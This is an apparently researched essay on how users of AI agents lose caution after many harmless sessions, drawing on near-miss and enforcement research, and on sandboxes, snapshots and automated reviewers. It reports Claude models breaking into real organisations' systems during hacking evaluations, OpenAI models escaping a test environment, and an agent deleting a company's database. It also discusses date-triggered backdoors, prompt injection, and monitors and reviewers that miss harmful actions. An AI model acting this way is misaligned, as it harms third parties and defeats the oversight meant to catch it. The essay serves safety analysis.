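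Some relief after a near-miss can be reasonable, because it is evidence that a lapse doesn't always end in disaster. But it is also evidence about how often lapses happen. Suppose a company expects its agents to connect to a live customer database by mistake once a year. It thinks the chance that such a lapse destroys data is equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. Over the next year there are 20 lapses, all harmless. The lower figure now looks more plausible, and the average chance of destruction per lapse falls from 5.5% to about 2.2%. But if lapses continue at 20 a year, the company should expect to lose data about every two years and four months, rather than every 18 years as it first expected. A manager who noticed only that the lapses were harmless would miss the more important evidence, which is how often they happened.

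How people react to a near-miss also depends on how they describe it to themselves. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) asked why people are often underprepared for known hazards such as hurricanes. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, explains the distinction that came out of this work between "resilient" near-misses, in which people conclude that the system withstood the threat, and "vulnerable" ones, in which they think of a disaster that almost happened.

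People who took the resilient view were less likely to protect themselves against the next hazard. Information about the harm that had nearly occurred counteracted this, and later experiments by Dillon and Tinsley found the same pattern. But the vulnerable version mostly just removed the false reassurance, since people who read it were about as likely to take precautions as people who had heard of no near-miss.

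Suppose an agent deletes a storage volume while tidying up a test system, and the volume turns out to be empty. "No customer data affected" and "the same token could have deleted the customer database" are both true descriptions of this event. The experiments suggest that people who hear the first description will be less careful than if they had never heard about the deletion.

Professional knowledge may not help much. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes studies of floods and hurricanes in which both risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after near-misses.

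Studies of real hazards have less consistent results. *Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* compared residents before and after a fire that narrowly spared them. Afterward, residents thought the risk had gone down, but their intentions to take nine kinds of precaution went up, though they may not have acted on them. Dillon also describes research by Dow and Cutter on two hurricanes in 1996. Some people in South Carolina had evacuated for the first, which missed them, but that experience had only a minor effect on whether they evacuated for the second.

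The best evidence about organisations comes from airlines. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) asked whether an industry with so few accidents could keep improving. Madsen says in The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016) that airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, but learned from near-misses only when the danger was obvious. He also says that airlines pay more attention to near-misses than any other industry. AI companies have only a few years' experience of agents, so it would be surprising if they already did better.

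### How a departure from the rules becomes normal

A single near-miss can leave one manager overconfident, and a series of them can change what a whole organisation regards as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this shift in standards the normalization of deviance, in a study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986.

The shuttle's booster rockets consisted of segments, with rubber O-rings to seal the joints between them. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rings, but after an early flight engineers found that it had. In Vaughan's account, a cycle then began:

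1. Engineers found damage that the design did not allow for, and officially recorded it as a risk.
2. They analysed it and concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety.
3. Managers formally accepted the risk.
4. The shuttle flew and returned safely, and the damage they had accepted became part of what they expected next time.

Each round made the next one easier. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold would stop the rings from sealing properly. Their managers overruled them, and seven people died. The shuttle had returned safely from all 24 earlier missions, but a record that short is compatible with a loss rate as high as one flight in eight. Vaughan concluded that the people involved had mostly followed procedure rather than recklessly broken the rules, and that through this procedure they had gradually come to accept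 the damage as normal.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied the idea to agents in Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He starts from the premise that a language model's output is unreliable, so other software should check it before anything acts on it. Companies increasingly let agents act without these checks, even though researchers keep showing that attackers can take over an agent by hiding instructions in a document or web page. Usually nothing bad happens, so a temporary shortcut becomes standard practice, and people skip human oversight because "it worked last time". Rehberger thinks competition speeds this up, and he notes that vendors promote agents while warning that the agents could compromise a customer's system.

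He also describes a failure that could be entirely absent from a pooled record. If an attacker trained a model to misbehave only on certain dates, every session before the first of those dates would look safe, so a million clean sessions would be no more informative about this danger than 750. On that first date, many users would be harmed at once.

The comparison with Challenger is strongest where a company has identified a hazard, continued anyway, and then treated the lack of disasters as evidence that it was right. It also fits cases where a standard can shift without anyone deciding to abandon it. In a post also called *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) asks whether anyone will care about these attacks while there are no prominent examples of serious economic harm.

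The two situations differ in other respects. NASA had a written design requirement and could measure the damage to the rings after a flight. Rules for agents are new and few companies publish theirs, so outsiders often can't tell what anyone is deviating from. A company can also withdraw an agent's permission in minutes, but nobody could recall a shuttle in flight. Some relaxation is also justified. Anthropic says it now gives Claude wider access because better safeguards have made failures less likely and doing without agents now means giving up more. That may be correct, but an organisation that was normalizing a hazard would probably offer a similar explanation sincerely.

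Rehberger gives examples of risky products but doesn't measure any company's standards over time. Vaughan's evidence is much more detailed, but it comes from a case that ended in disaster. Organisations that rightly relaxed a rule don't attract this sort of study. To show normalization at an AI company, a researcher would need its written rules, the exceptions it granted and the reasons it gave, ideally from before anything went wrong.

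### Test runs that reached real systems

A recent case shows that a developer can learn a lot from its own records, but that this can take a long time. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier that its own models had broken out of a test environment. The Claude models were doing hacking exercises that required them to find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected by mistake.

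Anthropic had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some relevant transcripts, and in August staff came across a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic published a longer assessment in September.

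The four incidents involved seven runs. Dividing the six runs behind the first three incidents by 141,000 gives a rate of 1 in 23,500, while dividing all seven by 481 million gives 1 in 69 million. To estimate the chance that a model will attack a real system when somebody accidentally connects it to the internet during a hacking exercise, one would instead have to divide by only the runs in which this mistake occurred, and those were probably far fewer. A huge pooled record can therefore make a failure look almost impossible if it could not have happened in most of the sessions.

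Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to have believed that everything was a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that their targets were real, and had pursued the task recklessly. It said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs. New automated monitors that Anthropic tested, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the most worrying incident because the reasoning led them to treat the setting as simulated.

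Anthropic had reported milder examples of both behaviours when it released earlier models, but its pre-release tests gave no warning of anything this severe. It writes that the incidents changed its view of how serious the consequences of known problems could be. With hindsight, the milder examples look like the damaged O-rings. But thorough testing turns up many odd behaviours that never lead to anything, and a company can't treat each one as a warning of disaster.

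In one incident, the model stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real. When Anthropic restarted the run from earlier points, the model usually carried on attacking, so the original stop may have been luck rather than resilience. Developers have an advantage over most industries because they can rerun an agent many times to find out how close a near-miss came to failure. NASA couldn't fly the same mission again to see how often it would have failed.

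The case is less informative about everyday use. Anthropic had switched off the models' usual safeguards against hacking for these tests, and it considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. There is also no evidence that months of safe tests had made its staff less careful. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluation group, access to transcripts and employees for an outside check. Some failures will still be found outside the company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing.

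### What incident reports would have to contain

Users and small companies can't search 481 million transcripts, so they have to rely on shared reports for a description of the risk. Public lists of AI incidents lack session counts, and they contain few near-misses because people seldom publish failures that did no harm.

Incidents go unreported in other fields too. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) commissioned research into a near-miss reporting system for tow-truck drivers and others who work at the roadside, because so many non-fatal incidents there go unreported. Leaders seem to affect how much people report. According to BYU News, people at NASA reported more near-misses when leaders put safety first, and fewer when the safety climate was weak. A fall in reports can therefore mean either that a system has become safer or that people have stopped reporting problems.

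Companies can estimate how many failures they miss by comparing two ways of finding them, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. Suppose customers report 40 failures in a month and a search of the logs finds 50, with 20 appearing in both. The search found half of the failures that customers reported. If it also found half of the failures that customers didn't report, there were about 100 in total, including 30 that neither method found. The estimate will be too low if some failures are hard to find by either method, as silent damage is likely to be.

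A useful incident report would give the model version, the agent's permissions, what the agent did, whether anyone could undo it, and what prevented worse harm. For a near-miss, the last item matters most, because a volume that happened to be empty calls for a different response than a system that refused the command. The company would also have to state how many sessions it ran with similar access and tasks. A user could then look up the incident rate for, say, agents that can delete storage volumes, without millions of sessions that only edited text diluting it.

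A company that searches its logs thoroughly and publishes the results will appear to have more failures than a competitor that never looked, which gives companies a reason not to search or publish. Failure counts would be fairer to compare if companies also reported how many sessions they examined, what method they used, and how many planted failures that method caught in a trial.

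## Which interventions tested in experiments restore caution?

Even if a company measured its agents' failure rate exactly and showed it beside every permission prompt, users might still judge the risk by their own harmless sessions. Researchers have therefore also tested remedies that change what people experience, or that have people decide before experience can influence them. Some of these would probably make agent users more careful, but others could make them bolder.

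### Practising with simulated outcomes

A simulator can show users thousands of sessions in minutes, including failures they haven't encountered themselves. If users are overconfident only because they have seen too few sessions, this should help.

Hogarth and Soyer (2011), in *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, asked when people judge probabilities better from experience than from a description. They call experience "kind" when it gives a fair picture of what can happen and "wicked" when it misleads people. 750 clean sessions with an agent are wicked because they leave out the catastrophic failure. The working-paper version, Soyer's *Experiencing Simulated Outcomes*, describes an experiment with seven well-known probability problems. Even people with no statistical training answered accurately after watching simulated outcomes one at a time, and many preferred learning this way.

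Judging probabilities better doesn't always make people more careful. *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays* (Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley, 2013) compared several ways of explaining an investment's risk, including a "risk tool" that combined sampled outcomes with a graph. People who used the tool put more money into the risky fund. They had drawn an average of only 14.5 returns each before the computer filled in the rest, so some might have invested more because they had seen too few bad years.

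Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2015), in *Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience*, ruled out that explanation. They described a stock index's past returns to 105 students, who chose one of five investments, ranging from a guaranteed 3.6% return to the index itself with no protection. The students then drew 130 simulated yearly returns and chose again. About 35% moved to a riskier investment and 16% to a safer one. Most of the students had seen many bad years by then. A perfectly representative sample would have contained 12 index losses of more than 20%, and three-quarters of the students saw between 8 and 16.

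The students' choices may well have improved, because they understood the risks better after the simulation and, on average, didn't regret taking more risk. However, each had only about 20 Swiss francs to invest. A vendor still can't assume that a realistic simulator will make users more careful.

The best evidence that simulation can increase caution comes from medicine. *Educating physicians on strong opioids by descriptive versus simulated-experience formats* (Wegwarth, Spies and colleagues, 2022) reports two randomised trials with German doctors, one with 300 general practitioners and one with 300 pain specialists. German guidelines caution against long-term use of strong opioids for chronic pain not caused by cancer, but doctors often prescribe them this way. Half of the doctors read a table of benefits and harms per 100 patients. The others watched the same benefits and harms develop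 over 12 simulated months. Nine months later, about 70% of the doctors reported what they had prescribed since.

| Change in prescriptions per 100 patients | After the table | After the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| General practitioners, strong opioids | −2.2 | −3.9 |
| General practitioners, weak opioids | +1.4 | −3.8 |
| Pain specialists, strong opioids | −1.4 | −3.3 |
| Pain specialists, weak opioids | +0.6 | −2.3 |

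The effects are modest relative to the doctors' starting rates of 22 to 27 strong-opioid prescriptions per 100 patients. They are also self-reported. At the follow-up, doctors saw the prescribing plans they had stated earlier and reported how far they had departed from them, which may have encouraged them to claim they had followed through.

The simulation improved doctors' estimates of benefits and harms about as much as the other format did, and after either one, fewer than 10% could say roughly how many patients get substantial pain relief. In a similar trial, *Educating Pharmacists on the Risks of Strong Opioids*, people who read the table gave accurate estimates more often than people who used the simulation. So simulated experience may change how much a risk influences decisions without changing what people believe about it. Users who know the failure rate and still skip the check need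 that kind of remedy.

But the same method can also reduce fear. *Vaccination Intention Following Receipt of Vaccine Information Through Interactive Simulation vs Text* (Wegwarth, Mansmann and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,255 unvaccinated adults in Germany who were hesitant about the COVID-19 vaccine. Those who used a simulation of the vaccine's benefits and harms became more willing to get it than those who read the same information as text.

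These results may differ because simulation gives common outcomes more weight and rare ones less. The harms of long-term opioids are common enough to appear among 100 simulated patients. Serious harm from a vaccine is rare, so a simulation shows almost only people who are unharmed.

A catastrophic agent failure is more like the vaccine's rare harms. If hard-to-reverse damage occurs in 1 in 1,870 sessions, about 93% of people who ran 130 simulated sessions would see none, and would remember 130 more safe sessions. A better simulator would show whole years. At five sessions per working day, about 10 of 20 simulated years would include at least one such failure. This works only if the failure is fairly common. If a catastrophe happens once in 100,000 sessions, there is a 78% chance that 20 simulated years would contain none, so the simulator would have to show something larger, such as a year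 at a company with hundreds of users.

Simulation doesn't seem to teach the general lesson about small samples either. In one test, people who trained with simulated data did no better afterwards on questions where sample size mattered, no matter how much they had improved at the practice task. The researchers suspected that people also need an explicit explanation.

### Failures planted in training

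A trainer can expose every trainee to a few failures early on instead of simulating whole careers. This deliberately makes failures far more frequent than in real use, so that trainees have one to remember when the system looks reliable.

In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while the others learned only that it could be wrong. Those who had seen it fail later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, although they still didn't check everything they should have. Similarly, in the life-support experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, students who had experienced an early failure were less likely to accept a later wrong diagnosis.

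Both experiments resemble agent supervision more closely than gambles do, but they were small and lasted hours. The largest workplace test of a similar idea is far less encouraging. Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails, which imitate messages meant to steal passwords, and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues followed about 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health through ten such campaigns over eight months. The rate at which trained employees fell for the fake emails was less than two percentage points below the rate for untrained employees. Most people who reached a lesson spent less than a minute on it.

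Two differences may explain why planted failures worked so much better in the laboratory. The students knew that catching faults was their job, whereas hospital staff were trying to get through their email. Failures also made up a much larger share of the cases the students saw, with one wrong diagnosis among about 5 or 20 correct ones. Someone who receives 50 emails a day gets more than 8,000 in eight months, so ten fakes are themselves rare events and may have as little influence as rare events usually do.

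The equivalent for an agent user is a fake dangerous command among the permission prompts. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is fake, a user who judges risk by their last ten prompts will have a fake among them about 1% of the time. At 1 in 20, this rises to 40%, but few developers would tolerate that many fakes for long. A more tolerable schedule might put most of the fakes in the first few sessions and add a few whenever the user grants a new kind of access.

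When a user approves a fake deletion, the tool should list the files that would have been lost and show whether any backup covered them. If it only reports that the deletion was a drill, the user learns that they can approve a deletion without reading it and lose nothing, which they were already learning from real prompts. A drill also has to look like a real mistake by an agent. If every fake contains an obviously reckless command, users will learn to spot those and still approve a routine-looking command that points at the wrong folder.

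### Showing what the other choice would have brought

A person who takes a precaution usually doesn't learn what would have happened without it, which psychologists call the forgone outcome. When disasters are rare, showing people forgone outcomes mostly makes them value their precautions less, because in nearly every session nothing would have gone wrong without the precaution.

In several experiments, people gave rare losses too little weight even though the screen showed them what both options paid.

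It can even lead people to choose a plainly worse option. Erev and Marx describe a choice between a 50% chance of winning 9 and a 50% chance of winning 6, with nothing otherwise. When the two payoffs tended to come in different rounds, people chose the better gamble less often after they had seen outcomes. Choosing the first gamble looks like a mistake in rounds where only the second pays, and these rounds are about as common as those where only the first pays.

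Another experiment they report shows that people's choices depend heavily on which comparisons they see. In each round, participants chose between a sure zero and two gambles, and saw all three results. In one version, one gamble paid plus or minus 8, the other paid plus or minus 4, and one always won when the other lost. Zero was therefore never the best result, and people chose it only 12% of the time. In the other version, the gambles won and lost together, so zero was the best result in nearly half of the rounds. People chose it about a third of the time, although the gambles were now slightly better than zero on average.

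An agent user who reads every command is in the first situation. Nearly every check turns out to be unnecessary, and accurately showing the user what would have happened without the checks would only make this more obvious.

Showing people forgone outcomes helps with the opposite problem, too much caution. Someone who gave up agents after one bad failure could see what the agent would have done with their recent tasks, and so learn that it usually works. This would weaken the hot stove effect.

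A tool could also show forgone outcomes selectively, for example by reporting that a command it blocked would have erased 300 customer records. Research on near-misses suggests that such a report would at least stop people from feeling reassured by a lucky escape. But selective reports give a biased picture of the agent, and users who noticed the bias might start to discount the reports.

### Small penalties that come often

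Gentle enforcement attaches a small penalty to most careless acts, rather than trying to make people think about a rare disaster.

Suppose that approving a command without reading it saves a user one minute. A company wants to make this unprofitable, so it decides that a skipped review should cost two minutes on average. It could do this in either of two ways:

- a delay of 2.5 minutes after 80% of skipped reviews, since 0.8 × 2.5 = 2
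- a 200-minute training course after 1% of skipped reviews, since 0.01 × 200 = 2

A user who knew these figures and cared only about averages would read the command under either policy. Suppose instead that the user recalls five occasions when they skipped a review and asks whether skipping left them better off.

Under the first policy, skipping looks like a bad idea if at least three of the five led to a delay, because three delays average 1.5 minutes per occasion, more than the minute saved. The chance of three or more is 94%. Under the second policy, a single training course among the five would be enough, as it averages 40 minutes per occasion. But the chance that the five include one is

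1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

So the frequent small penalty deters this user about 94% of the time and the rare large one about 5% of the time, though the average penalty is the same. If the user remembers 20 occasions, the figures rise to over 99% and 18%. The user would have to recall 69 skipped reviews to have a better-than-even chance of remembering one that led to a training course.

People who have only read about the penalties tend to react the other way. Erev points out that Kahneman and Tversky found most people preferred a small sure loss to a rare huge one, which seems to support rare, severe fines. A company that announced the training course might therefore see careful behaviour in the first week and conclude that the policy worked. Erev and Marx similarly criticise field experiments on "nudges", small changes meant to steer people's choices, because most of these experiments measure only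 the initial reaction.

The American Technion Society's *High-Tech Future* describes research led by Kinneret Teodorescu on whether frequent inspections or large fines better deter rule-breaking. In four studies, 816 students and online workers repeatedly faced temptations to break a rule. Frequent inspections with small fines reduced violations more than rare inspections with large fines of the same average cost. This held when the researchers announced the size of the fine in advance, and the advantage was greatest for people who had broken the rule most often before enforcement began.

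The advantage was larger when the rarer inspections were very infrequent, and it disappeared when they were moderately likely. We should expect this if small samples are the cause, because a moderately common penalty turns up in most small samples. A company that already reviews a fair share of its developers' approvals would probably gain little by making reviews more frequent and consequences milder.

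Erev and Marx also give an example from university exams. Proctors used to draw up a seating map, which could later serve as evidence of cheating and justify a harsh punishment. When researchers asked proctors to delay the map and first move students who seemed to be looking around to the front row, cheating fell. Moving took a student about a minute and required no proof. Similarly, drivers who had barely qualified for a speeding ticket later sped about a third less often than drivers who had narrowly avoided one, while more than doubling the fine added only a little to the effect.

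Research on workplace safety gives less support to small penalties. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* reports studies in which high penalties made enforcement work better but low ones did not. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* found larger effects when inspectors imposed penalties or citations than when they only inspected or advised, but the one randomised trial of enforcement it covers showed no effect. The included studies didn't say how large the penalties were or how consistently inspectors imposed them, so they can't show whether frequent penalties work better than severe ones.

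These results contradict the experiments less directly than they seem to. The experiments held the average penalty constant and made it frequent, whereas a low fine from an inspector who seldom comes may cost a firm less than obeying the rule would. Firms may also calculate expected costs, which makes their choice closer to a decision from description. One finding does fit the experiments well. ISHN's *Study* (2015), a trade-press summary of research on American workplaces, reports strong evidence that actual citations and penalties reduce injuries, but only limited to mixed evidence that the threat of an inspection does.

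For an agent user, gentle enforcement might mean that the tool detects when someone approves a deletion within a second and prompts them to type the name of what they are about to delete. This takes ten seconds, so it could follow nearly every hasty approval of a command that is hard to undo. On a team, a colleague could send a short message instead.

The tool can detect a fast click but not whether the user understood the command, so users may learn to wait two seconds and then click. The Tesla drivers similarly learned to avoid lockouts while paying less attention to the road. Frequent consequences quickly teach people how to avoid those consequences, but not necessarily how to be more careful. It is harder to give the target's name without reading than to wait out a delay, though a user can still copy the name without thinking.

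### Penalties that push people towards something worse

A penalty on careless behaviour can also backfire if people have an even more careless option. Yakobi and colleagues showed this in the experiment with 246 online workers whose short-sightedness researchers later disputed. The workers were not told the odds, but after every choice they saw the results of all three options. The middle option had a 3% chance of a 20-point accident and otherwise earned 2 points. The most dangerous option had twice that chance of an accident and otherwise earned only 1.5 points. The researchers taxed the middle option, and each worker made 100 choices at each of two or three tax levels.

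| Safe option | Tax on the middle option | Accidents per 100 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 45% chance of 3 points | none | 1.9 |
| 45% chance of 3 points | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 45% chance of 3 points | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 1.35 points for sure | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| 1.35 points for sure | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| 0.6 points for sure | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 points for sure | 0.8 | 3.8 |

In every group, the higher tax made the safe option the best choice on average but led to more accidents than the lower tax did. Erev and colleagues report that many people had moved to the most dangerous option.

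The payoffs in a round without an accident explain why. A tax of 0.4 leaves the middle option paying 1.6 points, still more than the dangerous option's 1.5. A tax of 0.8 leaves it paying only 1.2, so the dangerous option pays more in the great majority of rounds. People who recall a few rounds, none with an accident, will think the dangerous option is a good way to avoid the tax.

Agent users have similar options. They can approve each action by hand, let an automated reviewer decide, or turn off review. If a company makes the automated reviewer more annoying, for example by delaying every action it flags, some users will go back to approving by hand. Others will find that turning off review is faster and, in nearly all of their sessions, just as safe. The company therefore has to penalize the no-review setting at least as heavily or remove it.

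Safe behaviour may also become more attractive if it sometimes earns a larger reward, even when the average stays the same. In the table, one version of the safe option gives a 45% chance of 3 points, which averages 1.35, and the other gives 1.35 for certain. At the same tax, people with the first version had about a third fewer accidents. The comparison is rough because the two groups came from different studies, but it fits the rest of the evidence, since 3 points is often the best result on the screen and 1.35 seldom is.

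Some precautions against agent disasters are also useful in ordinary sessions. A developer who keeps a history of every file version can use it several times a week to undo an agent's clumsy edits, and is therefore less likely to stop keeping it. Developers don't see this regular benefit from a separate backup that they use only after losing a database.

### Deciding once, before the safe sessions

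All the remedies so far try to counteract the effect of experience on people's choices. Another approach avoids the need for this by having people choose a precaution once, early on, in a form that doesn't require them to choose it again.

*The effect of experience on using a safety device* (Yechiam, Erev and Barron, 2006) examined Israeli drivers who had bought car radios with a detachable front panel. Removing the panel makes the radio useless to a thief. The drivers had theft in mind when they bought the radio, but they then had to decide whether to remove the panel every time they parked, and they did so less often as time went on.

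Most users can lose a daily precaution within a year even if the chance of quitting on any given day is small. Suppose users copy important files to a separate drive before each day's work with an agent, and each day have a 1% chance of giving up the habit for good. After 250 working days, only about 8% of them would still be making the copies. If they had scheduled the copy once instead, all of them would still have it except those who had taken the trouble to turn it off.

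Laboratory evidence suggests that early decisions would also be more cautious. In the warning experiments by Barron and colleagues, students who had to pick one button for all 100 rounds were more cautious than students who chose round by round, even when the second group had read the warning at the start. But such comparisons don't show how many people would accept a binding commitment, or how many would cancel it after a few hundred safe sessions.

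The opioid trials offer a little evidence that intentions can last. After nine months, more than 90% of doctors in both groups reported having reduced strong opioids at least as much as they had intended. Wegwarth and colleagues found that this share was slightly higher among doctors who had used the simulation, at 98% in both trials. But the doctors gave these reports just after seeing their earlier answers, and nobody checked the reports against prescription records.

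The obvious time for agent users to decide which actions will always need approval is when they first connect an agent to something valuable. They could also require a colleague's agreement or a day's wait before the list can be changed. The delay matters because users are most tempted to loosen a rule in the middle of a task, when an approval prompt is holding them up.

Users who commit early also decide with the least information. A new user may be frightened by a recent story and commit to checks that take more time than they save. Models also improve, so a sensible rule can become a waste of time within months. An expiry date on the commitment would solve part of this. The user would have to choose again every six months, say, with the failure statistics in front of them and no task waiting. Experience would still influence that choice, but only twice a year instead of at every prompt.

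### Which remedy has the best support

Gentle enforcement has the strongest evidence for making people more careful. Several experiments with real payoffs compared it with an equally costly alternative, and it worked in exam rooms. There is also a clear explanation of why it should work and when it should stop working. The main doubt is whether a company can detect carelessness well enough to respond to it.

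Failures planted in training rank second. Two experiments on supervising automation agree, and their task was close to the agent user's, but the phishing study gives serious reason to doubt that drills work when they are rare and people are busy with something else. Deciding once in advance ranks third because few experiments have tested it as a remedy over months of use. If it does work, it could well be the most useful of the five for catastrophes, since it doesn't depend on people continuing to feel at risk.

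Simulated experience ranks fourth because it has made people more careful about common harms but bolder about rarer ones, and catastrophic agent failures are rare. It ranks this low even though it has been tested in larger randomised trials than most of the other interventions. Showing people forgone outcomes, meaning the results of options they didn't choose, ranks last. Researchers have studied this thoroughly, and most of the evidence is against doing it when losses are rare.

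None of the experiments behind this ranking involved an AI agent. People pressed buttons, chose investments, wrote prescriptions, sat exams or ran simulated equipment. Anthropic's study with 1,053 testers planted dangerous commands among an agent's permission prompts to measure vigilance rather than to test a remedy. The closest study to a trial of advance decisions is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which had people write rules for an agent. It covered one simulated day, so it doesn't show whether the rules would still work after several hundred safe sessions.

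## What protects users whose caution has already faded?

A user who approves every permission prompt without reading it has almost no chance of noticing a dangerous command in time. That chance is *q* in the formula for when a check is worthwhile. Other measures reduce *p*, the chance that an action is catastrophic, or *L*, the loss if it is, without changing *q*. They can work as well in a user's thousandth session as in the first, provided nobody loosens them.

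### Limiting what the agent can reach

A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces around an agent. The user chooses which folders the agent can change and which internet addresses it can contact, and gets a prompt only when the agent tries to go beyond those limits. The limits also apply to any script or program that a command starts, so it matters less whether the command itself looks harmless.

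Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. Someone who used to see 50 prompts a day would see 8. This figure doesn't show whether accidents became less common, though users may read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them.

A sandbox doesn't protect what the user puts inside it, so an agent that can edit a project folder can ruin the project. Anthropic says that Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, lets users share a folder as read-only or allow changes but not deletions. Users also have to reconfigure a sandbox whenever the agent needs something new.

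Narrow credentials apply the same idea to online services. In the web version of Claude Code, the real credentials for a code repository never enter the sandbox. The agent holds a limited credential, and a separate program checks each request before attaching the real token. For example, it checks that the request changes only the branch the user selected. The user has nothing to approve. If PocketOS's token had been similarly limited, the deletion would have failed even though nobody was watching.

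### Making mistakes reversible

A backup can greatly reduce the loss from a failure, though it doesn't prevent the failure. Suppose that losing a project means 300 hours of rebuilding. With a copy made every night, the user loses half a day's work on average and might spend two hours restoring the rest, for a total of about 6 hours. If the copy is unusable one time in ten, the average loss is still only about 35 hours.

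Backups have to be stored where the agent can't reach them, unlike the ones PocketOS lost along with its database. A backup also can't unsend an email or undo a password leak.

A newer approach is to let a command run and then decide whether to keep the result. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that works in four steps:

1. It saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, which has no connection to the internet.
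2. It runs the command and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted.
3. A second AI model compares these effects with what the user asked for.
4. If the model objects, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

Their example shows why reading a command is sometimes not enough. The command "make clean && make" normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. But a file in the project defines what "clean" does, and in one of their two workspaces it deletes the source code and its whole history. Even an attentive user would see the same command in both.

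Of 682 tasks that could easily lead to harm, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. Of another 102 tasks, which the researchers built to hide the harm inside a tool, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper and 35.3% to 94.1% with the others. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks where the tool was harmless.

Restoring a snapshot can't undo anything that has left the workspace, so Caper cuts off the network. When an agent has to change things on someone else's server, the server's owner has to provide a way to undo the changes, as Railway now does for 48 hours after a deletion.

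### Automated reviewers

Several companies now have a second AI model, instead of the user, review actions that have to leave the sandbox and can't be undone. In the version of Claude Code's auto mode that Anthropic described in March 2026, the reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. It doesn't review file reads or edits to files within the project. Anthropic reasons that users can check edits through version control, which keeps a history of every file. Users without version control don't have that protection.

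A fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first one flagged. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents that Anthropic employees were using, and the two together blocked 0.4%. At about 40 actions per session, adding the second stage cuts needless blocks from three per session to one every six sessions. However, it also raised the share of real overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

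The 17% comes from 52 cases, so the true rate is uncertain (about 9% to 30%), and those cases can't include actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to "clean up" proposed code doesn't give permission to overwrite its history.

Anthropic gave no matching figure for human approvers in March, but it measured one in a later study with planted dangerous commands. Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands, while the testers refused 13.6%. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused only 6 that auto mode had allowed. Adding these testers as a second check would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. People working on their own projects might catch more of what auto mode misses,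 but nobody has published how they would do on the 52 subtler cases.

Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he pointed out that 11% still gets through and wanted more independent confirmation. He also wrote that he had become keener to run agents without access to anything they could use to do harm, because the latest models are skilled at finding ways through firewalls.

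OpenAI and Cursor have similar reviewers, both called Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's version with 10,000 actions by its coding agent, Codex. The agent took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, where they needed no review. The other 720 would have prompted the user if there were no reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after three. According to OpenAI's documentation, turning on the reviewer changes who answers the agent's requests to leave the sandbox but doesn't widen the sandbox itself.

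Before deciding whether to block a command, Cursor's reviewer can open the file that the command would run. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. They don't report how often it misses actions it should block.

| Source | What the reviewer judged | Harmful actions approved | Acceptable actions blocked |
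|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real overreaching actions and 10,000 ordinary ones | 17% | 0.4% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | Invented overreaching actions, and real requests that users had approved | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | The planted commands from the tester study | 11% | not given |
| Gomes and McPeak | Ordinary use of Cursor | not given | not given |

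Each company chose its own test cases, so these figures don't show whose reviewer is best. The two rates for harmless actions also cover different sets of actions, since OpenAI's counts only requests to leave the sandbox.

### When the user's request is vague

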